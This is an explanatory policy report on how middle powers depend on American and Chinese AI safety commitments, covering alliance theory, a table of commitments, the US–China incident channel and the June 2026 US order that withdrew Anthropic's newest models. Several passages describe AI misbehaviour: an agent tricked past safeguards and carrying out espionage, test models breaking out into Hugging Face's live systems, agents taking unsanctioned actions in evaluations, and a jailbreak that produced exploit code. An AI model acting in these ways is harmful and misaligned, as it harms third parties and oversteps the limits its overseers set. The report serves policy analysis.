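# How middle powers depend on a leading AI power's safety and security commitments

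## What does it mean for one state's safety to depend on another state's AI commitments?

A few companies in the United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at any given time, known as frontier AI. In *Sovereign by necessity*, a draft article from the University of Surrey, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) put the two countries' share of the computing power behind these models at about ninety per cent. People may use the models to attack hospitals and ministries in other countries, which may need the same models to defend themselves. An accident in a foreign laboratory may also harm these countries, even though their governments have no authority over the laboratory.

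A middle power's safety depends partly on commitments, which are pledges by other governments and by companies to do or not do something. Weak states have long relied on strong states' promises, so much of the vocabulary for describing this dependence comes from the theory of military alliances, though parts of that theory need adjusting to fit AI.

### Leading powers and middle powers

A leading AI power is a state that hosts developers of frontier AI and can direct them. Today that means the United States, with China second. The United States used this power in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led the developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from users worldwide.

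"Middle power" is harder to define, because scholars of international relations have never agreed whether military strength, regional influence, conduct in international bodies or a state's own description of itself should decide who counts. Writers on AI narrowed the term to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found wealth a poor guide, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several members of the G7. They instead define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that currently hosts no frontier developer, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some say in how others deploy the models.

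Schwab and colleagues count a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer if a developer headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a model that would qualify as a frontier model under California's Senate Bill 53, which sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies below that threshold. France is therefore a middle power in AI, even though it has nuclear weapons.

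Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* instead defines middle powers as states that have serious military ambitions for AI but lack the means to own the full "stack", from chips and data centres to models. That definition suits a discussion of warfare. For safety more broadly, the lack of a frontier developer matters more, because a state without one cannot set rules at the point where a model acquires its abilities.

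A dependent state is a middle power whose protection from AI harms rests partly on what a leading AI power does. Woodward and Rogoyski consider every state except the two producers dependent in varying degrees, but they concede that basic security failings still account for most successful computer intrusions. A government can therefore remove a good share of today's danger without anyone's permission by patching its systems and changing its default passwords. The exposure that worries Woodward and Rogoyski lies mostly in the future and grows as the models improve.

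### Two kinds of harm, and why borders do little to stop them

Misuse is people using AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. The best-known case so far is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the operators built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer) and got past its safeguards by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated eighty to ninety per cent of the tactical work, which included scouting networks, finding and exploiting weaknesses, collecting passwords and sorting the stolen data. The campaign had roughly thirty targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Only a small number of the intrusions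 succeeded, and the agent's output contained so many made-up results that the operators had to check it by hand. The safeguards that failed belonged to an American company, and a government on the target list had no part in designing them.

Loss of control, by contrast, means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot readily stop. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident that began as a test of some of its strongest models, with their safeguards turned down, in an environment the company believed was sealed off. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw, and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Much of the press wrote that the models had "gone rogue", a phrase Woodward and Rogoyski reject. They say the models followed their instructions to find complex paths through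 a computer system, and the failures were those of the people who lowered the safeguards and did not properly seal the environment.

That is a fair point about blame, and it makes the episode a borderline example of loss of control. But the point matters less to a bystander. Hugging Face had written neither the instructions nor the rules of the test, and the route the models took did not depend on which country the target's servers were in. The episode was also not the only one of its kind. Schwab and colleagues report that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people across ten of its evaluation runs.

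Both kinds of harm cross borders for the same reasons. Countries run the same operating systems and browsers, so a flaw that a model finds in one country's systems also exists in the others'. A developer also determines a model's dangerous abilities during training, and every product later built on the model inherits them, wherever it is used. A 2017 incident that did not involve AI gives an idea of how fast harm can spread. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) recounts how self-spreading malicious code disrupted hospitals across England and accidentally spread through more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide before a young researcher found a way to switch it off. The badly maintained, interconnected systems that let it spread are still in place.

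### Four things a dependent state relies on

A dependent state relies on the leader for at least four kinds of protection, and the leader may supply some without the others.

A middle power's safety depends partly on prevention by the leading power's developers. It relies on them to protect their models from theft, stop criminals from easily turning them to harm, and keep tests inside the laboratory. A middle power can write rules for its own market, but Schwab and colleagues found that, outside the European Union, none of the jurisdictions they mapped legally requires a model's developer to evaluate it.

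Another is defence, here meaning models good enough to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker uses them. This requires frontier access, the ability of a state's government, firms and defenders to use frontier AI. In *Import Imperatives*, an essay on why middle powers should buy AI abroad, Leicht argues that attackers will get near-frontier models anyway, by stealing them, tricking them past their safeguards or downloading open ones, and that a country defending itself with something weaker would be at an unacceptable disadvantage. He grants that nobody yet knows whether better AI favours attack or defence overall, but his argument depends only on stronger models helping both.

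A state also depends on hearing about a dangerous capability or a laboratory accident in time to disconnect or patch systems. The formal channels for such warnings are limited. In the middle powers that Schwab and colleagues studied, incident-reporting duties mostly fall under regimes that legislators built for other purposes, and the rules do not require near misses to be reported.

Restraint, finally, means that the leader does not use AI to coerce the states that depend on it. In the extreme case, the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all other states and keep that position. No state has one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to abuse such an advantage over its adversaries, and concludes that this would be hard if they felt sure of what was coming and more manageable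 if they remained uncertain. Those adversaries might start a preventive war. A dependent ally has a less dramatic problem, because a supplier can put pressure on a customer without a decisive advantage. Leicht describes a supplier that first raises its prices or sells a weaker version, then rations supply, and in the most extreme case cuts the customer off.

Events in 2026 show how a state can have one of these without the others. In the spring Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release because, by the company's account, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave it to twelve partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than forty other organisations so that they could secure critical systems. The American government and the British institute also had it, and the European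 Union received an offer of access after talks. According to Chatham House, the rest of the world had no access as of early June. Withholding the model was a preventive step that benefited nearly everyone, but it also kept most governments from using the model for defence. In April the British institute published an evaluation of what Mythos could do in simulated attacks. A ministry in Jakarta or Nairobi could read this warning but could not use the model to secure its own systems.

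Open models offer the reverse combination. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the trained model and run it. British and American government testers found that it completed a simulated 32-step break-in of a corporate network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models, which were tested with their outer safeguards off. They also found that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Both a dependent state's defenders and its attackers can use such a model without anyone's permission.

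A leader's restraint is also separate from its carefulness and from its supply of models. The Hugging Face break-in involved no wish to coerce anybody, so a leader can mean well and still be careless. A leader that supplies excellent models every day could threaten to withdraw them, so the more a state relies on the leader for defence, the more it needs the leader's restraint. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes the general point that dependence on foreign AI exposes a country's political, economic and strategic systems to decisions made elsewhere.

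### Abandonment, entrapment and credibility

The standard terms for what can go wrong come from the study of military alliances. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Snyder (1984) argued that allies fear abandonment and entrapment, terms he credited to an earlier book by Michael Mandelbaum. He wrote about the European powers before 1914 and NATO in his own day. Allies have these fears because no authority above states enforces their agreements and no state can be sure of another's intentions.

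Abandonment is a partner's failure to give the protection or support a state relied on. Snyder at one point uses the word narrowly, for reneging on a specific alliance obligation. Rubin (2026), in *High, Dry and Allied*, summarises the idea more broadly as desertion by an ally in peace or war. The broad sense is more useful for AI, because a state may have built its defences around a foreign model that no treaty obliges anyone to supply.

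Entrapment means that a partner draws a state into a conflict or policy that does not serve the state's own interests. In Rubin's summary of Snyder, the danger is a reckless war. With AI, it could also be a policy, such as joining a technology embargo against the state's own best customer purely to keep access to models. Much of the writing on entrapment concerns weak allies that pull strong states into war, but strong states can also entrap weak ones. Ko (2026), in *Alliance Dilemmas Under the Trump Administration*, finds fears of both abandonment and entrapment in South Korea. President Trump suspended joint military exercises without consulting Seoul, which looked like a step towards abandonment, and his administration has also expected allies to share the costs of conflicts that the United States begins. Steps that reduce one risk tend to increase the other.

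Snyder also noticed that dependence is rarely one-sided. The European members of NATO needed American arms directly, while the United States needed Europe indirectly, to contain Soviet power. A weaker state's leverage therefore comes from whatever it can offer or withhold that the leader would miss.

A commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect that its maker will keep it when the time comes. Even a sincere promise may not be credible, because governments and their interests change. Costly signals and verification can help. A costly signal is an act that shows a state's intentions because it would demand too much of a state with other intentions. Verification means that outsiders check whether the state is keeping its word.

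### How far the nuclear umbrella is a guide

The obvious precedent is the nuclear umbrella, the American promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons if necessary. It covers more than thirty allies, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Nuclear Umbrella is Bent, Not Broken*. An article in Lawfare already makes the comparison, drawing on nuclear deterrence theory to propose "AI latency" as an answer to Europe's dependence.

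AI commitments most resemble nuclear guarantees in that the dependent state has reason to doubt them. In *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, van Hooft (2026) explains that an attack threatens the ally's existence but usually not the guarantor's, so the guarantor might hesitate to respond. Europeans had good reason to worry about this after 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and showed that its missiles could reach American cities. The United States responded by keeping thousands of soldiers on allied soil, a costly signal because any large attack would involve them. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group also gave allies some insight into American plans and a right to consultation. Doubt never went away, and van Hooft finds it growing again after the American threat to annex Greenland and a war on Iran that began without notice to allies.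 A state that depends on another's AI commitments faces the same gap in stakes, because if a wave of attacks hits several countries while computing power is short, the leader has its own hospitals to protect first.

The nuclear umbrella is a promise to defend an ally against a third country's missiles, but AI harm may start in the protector's own laboratories, as the Hugging Face case suggests. This weakens the comparison, because the ally then needs the protector to police itself, and stationing soldiers abroad doesn't show that it will.

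Private companies also control the means of protection. No American company decides which allies US nuclear weapons protect, but Anthropic chose most of the organisations that would receive Mythos, and the European Union had to talk to the company. A government's AI commitments therefore depend on its ability to make companies carry them out, and it can also stop companies from keeping commitments of their own.

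Defenders also need AI models every working day, whereas nuclear weapons protect an ally while held in reserve, and the ally can go decades without learning whether the promise behind them would be kept. Leicht points out that a country cannot stockpile AI capability as it might stockpile oil, so any change in supply affects defenders immediately. The change can also be partial, such as slower service or an older model, which is harder to protest against than an open breach. Daily use does give a dependent state constant evidence of how its supplier behaves. But that evidence comes mostly from ordinary days, and Chatham House warns that even close alignment with a superpower does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

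## What have the leading AI powers promised, and to whom?

Most published promises about AI safety come from American companies and are made to the US government, customers or the public. US agreements with friendly governments mainly cover trade, investment and research. The only agreement between governments that is mainly about AI incidents is between the United States and China, and it gives no role to anyone else.

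The value of such a promise to a dependent state depends on who can insist on it, whether a court would enforce it, who can cancel it, and what the state could do after a breach. The table covers these four points for the main commitments standing in late November 2026.

| Commitment | Who promises what | To whom | Legal force | Who can revoke it | What a foreign state can do after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
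| Company safety frameworks | Developers test models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards | The public | Voluntary, but California can penalise a large developer that ignores its own framework | The company | Protest, or restrict the company in its own market |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Customers and the public | Voluntary | Each company | Protest, or restrict the company in its own market |
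| California's Senate Bill 53 | Large developers publish and follow a framework and report serious incidents | The state of California | Binding, with civil penalties | California's legislature; Congress could override it | Ask California to act; it cannot seek penalties itself |
| Technology Prosperity Deals | The United States cooperates on research, standards and investment | The United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea | Political | Either government | Protest, or suspend its own cooperation |
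| British memoranda with three laboratories | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI help bring AI into government | The British government | Political | Either side | Buy from another supplier |
| Australian memorandum with Anthropic | Anthropic collaborates on safety and shares economic data | The Australian government | Political | Either side | Buy from another supplier |
| AI summit pledges | Governments endorse principles; companies promise safety measures | Other participants and the public | Political | Each participant | Raise the matter at the next summit |
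| US–China dialogue and channel | Each government discusses risks and warns the other of incidents | Each other | Political, without verification | Either government | China can stop sending warnings; third states have no role |
| China's offers to developing countries | Open models and cooperation on digital governance | Developing countries in general | Political | China, and its companies for future models | Keep using models it has already downloaded |

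### Promises to the public and the home government

In a safety framework, a developer describes which dangerous abilities it will test for, such as help with making biological weapons, and which safeguards it will add if it finds them. From 2023, Anthropic went further in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and promised to pause development of more capable models if its safeguards fell short. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on published plans for safety work and on reports about risk.

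One argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while its rivals continue, companies that take fewer precautions may take the lead, without making anyone abroad safer. But a pause now depends partly on how far ahead Anthropic is, which the Canadian or South Korean government cannot influence. Those governments also had no say in the rewrite, because Anthropic had not made the promise to anyone in particular and so needed no one's consent to withdraw it.

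California has given these previously voluntary frameworks some legal force. Since January 2026, Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company may still rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within thirty days. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

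This law can cover harm abroad, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes an incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people, whether or not they are Californians. But foreign governments have no standing to enforce it, since only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. Officials may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments as recipients. Schwab and colleagues also cite a comparison of the Californian and European rules by Gomez and colleagues, who found no duty to report near misses and no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. New York has also passed a law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act, which does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

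The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements, including a confidential framework for reviewing frontier models. The framework resulted from an executive order of 2 June 2026 and gives the government priority access to the models. In September, a group of advocacy organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They wrote on behalf of the American public, but the secrecy is at least as awkward for a foreign ministry, which cannot find out what the reviewers look for or whether they consider harm outside the United States.

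The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, to empower an internal team to check whether the monitoring works, to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee this work.

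One clause bears directly on other countries. The companies are to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and the wording does not limit this to American systems. If the clause had been in place in July, it would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. The signatories also speak of a positive future for "the American people and the world". Other countries are therefore meant to benefit, but they are not parties to the text, and each company is asked to build trust with "customers and the public".

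There is also no agreed way to tell whether a company has complied. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or settle on a single method of testing. They plan to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. If Congress did so, the duties would become harder to drop, but the companies would still owe them only to American authorities unless lawmakers gave foreign governments a role.

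### What Washington has offered its partners

The Technology Prosperity Deals are the American government's most prominent recent technology agreements with allies. The United States signed them with the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea in the autumn of 2025. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, describes them as variations on a template. They are memoranda of understanding, which governments use to record intentions without creating duties that a court could enforce.

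On safety, the deals provide for the countries' AI testing institutes to work together on measurement and standards. This could give a partner earlier knowledge of what new models can do, but it does not oblige Washington to share a warning or keep a model available. The template does not guarantee access to frontier models. Merchant wants Australia, which is negotiating its own deal, to insist on language that names frontier access as a priority and exempts Australia from export controls on frontier models. The British deal also depended on progress in unrelated trade talks, and that condition later gave Washington a way to suspend it.

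American officials have since put more effort into exports. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, they promised allies advanced and "sovereign" AI technology and rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes an export programme that lets partner countries' leading AI companies join the American supply chain, gives buyers access to financing through bodies such as the Export-Import Bank, and includes a technology corps within the Peace Corps that will help governments use AI in public services. A separate partnership with India covers digital infrastructure and "pro-innovation regulation".

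This is a substantial offer for a country short of money and engineers, and a hospital system that modernises with American help may well become more secure. But the United States is offering to sell and install technology, and a customer still has no assurance that the supply will continue in an emergency or that its government will hear about a dangerous flaw before attackers use it.

Summit pledges have reached more countries, and they have moved away from safety. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 signatories adopted at the first summit in 2023, focused heavily on safety. The declaration from the later New Delhi summit favoured "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that make room for innovation, MeriTalk reported. The G20, whose members include both leading powers and many middle powers, took a similar position in September 2026. The G20's *AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) begins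 with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth. G20 members also endorsed non-binding principles favouring light regulation, which their leaders are due to consider in December.

The strongest summit pledge came from companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers, including Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold. Each company was to choose its own thresholds, with input from trusted parties that included its "home government" where appropriate. The British and South Korean governments brokered the pledge, but it named only a developer's home government as having a part in setting the thresholds. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the pledge, and the two host governments had no agreed procedure for objecting.

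### What laboratories have promised foreign governments

A few governments have made agreements directly with the developers. The United Kingdom has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Australia has one with Anthropic. In these memoranda, a frontier developer makes its promise to a named foreign government.

The memoranda are modest in content. Merchant reports that the Australian memorandum covers collaboration on safety, the sharing of economic data and forecasts of infrastructure needs. She considers the British ones stronger because each commits the laboratory to putting AI to use in government. But she finds that they only partly address the supply of models for secure government use and do not cover the rest of the British market. A British bank or power company therefore has no assurance about when it will get a new model, what price it will be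 charged, or whether American customers will get the model first.

Under the fuller agreement Merchant describes, a laboratory would give the partner government models as capable as those it supplies in the United States, deliver new releases promptly, make them available on classified systems and avoid unreasonable limits on their use. It would also agree not to give the country's private customers lower priority. Neither country has all of these commitments. Australia has also signed a memorandum with Microsoft that includes commitments to continued investment in cloud and AI services, but Merchant still sees a need for terms on capacity, continuity and price.

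Even a better memorandum would have another weakness. American law may prevent the laboratory from keeping its promises to a foreign government, even if it wants to, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. Merchant therefore recommends agreements with both Washington and the companies.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China issued nearly identical statements on AI after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments said they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November, and establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House also claimed that they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", though the Chinese statement calls the technology AI.

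The statements leave unclear which events would count as incidents and what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had to guess at the details. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

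Triolo also said that each government would need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. Without mandatory reporting, a government could honour the agreement in full and still send no warning, because the company had not told it about the incident.

Two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

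War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other. Such measures can be useful without enforcement. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. The hotline led to later arrangements, which the United States and Russia extended to cyber crises in 2013. But a state can easily leave such a measure. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information about its armed forces that a European agreement called for.

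Third states gain something if the channel stops an AI accident from turning into a clash between nuclear powers, but they gain much less protection from the accident itself. The governments have announced no arrangement for passing warnings on to other countries, even about flaws in software used worldwide. An incident in a third country also might not trigger a warning. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, but a breach there would fall outside the trigger Triolo described because it would be in neither the United States nor China. An ally might still hear of an incident through its intelligence ties with Washington, but the channel does not entitle it to the information.

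Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported two versions of the understanding from him. In one, humans must take part in "any military decisions"; in the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second is far narrower, since it could allow AI to pick individual targets once an operation is under way.

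The governments released no written text, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, though one might have settled which version the leaders meant. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi urged both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention the military rule. So far, other governments can rely only on an American minister's television interview.

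### What China has offered its partners

China mainly offers other states access to its technology. The Atlantic Council finds that Beijing has built its appeal to developing countries around open-source technology, which it contrasts with the closed models of American companies. China has also worked with emerging economies on digital governance, for example through joint submissions to a United Nations compact on digital cooperation.

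This offer is firmer than any American memorandum in one respect. Neither Beijing nor the developer can take back an open-weight model once a ministry has downloaded it, so the ministry does not have to rely on a promise. The offer is weaker for future models. Merchant warns that as competition between the great powers grows, developers may have less reason to give their best systems away and governments may restrict releases. A state that has built its defences on free Chinese models would then be left with old models while attackers used better ones.

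China has also come closer than the United States to a general promise of restraint. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed the use of AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, as well as technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI. Dependent states fear such actions from a leader. But the initiative is a declaration of policy, and much of it reads as criticism of American export controls. No state can bring a complaint under it, and China alone would judge its own compliance. An offer of open models also does not include a duty to secure them against misuse or to warn users about dangerous flaws.

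### Where a foreign state does have rights

The clearest rights come from the European Union's own legislation, the AI Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models owe duties to European authorities if they sell in the European market, wherever they are based. The EU could impose these duties without a promise from Washington because of the size of its market, which few middle powers can match. Binding rules of any kind are uncommon among middle powers. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 per cent of provisions are binding.

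Countries outside the EU may benefit indirectly from its rules, though scholars disagree about how much. Schwab and colleagues describe Christoph's argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere but prepare the full safety paperwork only for Europe, which would leave other countries with little. Iradukunda argues that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for these models would end up applying European standards worldwide, because the code's safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate version for each market would be expensive. Iradukunda's argument is more persuasive for work done during training, such as removing a dangerous ability, than for reports and audits. Countries outside the EU still could not demand any of these measures, and Leicht doubts that European governments will have the political strength to enforce the rules against frontier developers.

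The closest thing to a right that Washington itself has granted is in defence trade rather than AI. Under AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, Washington certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own, which made Australia eligible for defence trade without individual licences. Merchant proposes the same treatment for frontier models. This would be more useful than another statement of friendship because it would exempt Australia in advance from a restriction that Washington might impose on everyone else. Washington could still withdraw the certification, but it would have to do so openly.

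Recent American rules have moved in the other direction for several middle powers. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States.

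## Can the leading power withdraw its protection?

The US government has never guaranteed its allies access to frontier models. In June 2026, it took some of that access away without warning when a Commerce Department order barred foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, from using Anthropic's two newest models. The order lasted eighteen days and is the best-documented case so far of abandonment in the broad sense.

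### From Project Glasswing to the June order

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the company's reasoning that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic reported that the roughly fifty initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June.

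On 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, many in the power, water, health and communications sectors. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put them in fifteen countries, though Anthropic's figure was "more than 15". Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a list obtained by the Financial Times, which included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before receiving the model, so some may still have been waiting when the rules changed ten days later.

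Anthropic released two new models built on the same underlying system on 9 June. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was given only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

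Anthropic responded by shutting both models down for all users, including Americans. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address may show that a user is in Seattle, but not whether the user is a French citizen.

Commerce began easing the controls two weeks later. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned more slowly for users abroad. The organisations approved on 26 June were American, and when the controls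 ended Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners, including the foreign ones.

### Did the government bar OpenAI or pressure it?

Washington also limited the release of a competing model during those weeks. On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, whose strongest version is called Sol, but gave it only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did this at the government's request and told officials who the partners were.

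Accounts differ on whether the government went beyond a request. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) says that government concerns "forced" the company into a staggered release, while Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) says that Washington "asked" for the limits. Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) says in one passage that the government barred OpenAI from a public release, but in another says only that the administration appeared to strong-arm the company.

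"Pressured" is probably the best word. None of these accounts cites an order like the one Anthropic received, and OpenAI presented its compliance as a short-term choice. It publicly objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners", among others. But OpenAI was considering the request two weeks after Commerce had shut down a competitor's best models, and it could hardly have ignored this.

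In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route for reviewing new models (S&P Global, 2026). An informal request is in some ways harder for a foreign government to deal with than an order, because there is no published text to challenge and the company can truthfully say that it agreed.

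### An unusual use of export law

The letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which the bureau uses to tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence to export something. Kessler told the committee that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, and that this one had no interagency review. The State Department, which manages relations with allies, therefore did not have to approve a decision that cut off all of them.

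Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the order's legal basis novel and uncertain. One rule cited in the letter covers military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but Commerce applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Commerce also assumed that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the export regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology itself. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but not the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or code. The bureau has treated comparable cloud computing as a service that these regulations do not cover.

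The government can counter that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities without holding its weights. The laboratory asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. According to the article, this argument is probably not enough, because under the same regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program does not count as an export, even though a patient engineer could reconstruct the source code from it.

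A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent. Even a strong legal objection would have done little to help an ally, because Anthropic complied immediately and a court takes far longer to rule.

### The stated reason and Anthropic's reply

In his letter, Lutnick cited national security but did not specify the danger. According to Axios, the administration said that Amazon had raised concerns about a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Kessler would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, and said the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

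Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, disputed that the finding justified a recall. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases.

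When the controls ended, Anthropic said that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Its earlier statement had not mentioned the exploit code. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that it says blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

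Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, and it ran these tests itself, but its claims are specific enough for others to check. The government has publicly offered little more than an assurance that it made an assessment. Kessler said that work was the responsibility of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic says researchers there had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the order may have had more to do with distrust of the company, or fear of what the model might do in future, than with the seriousness of this jailbreak.

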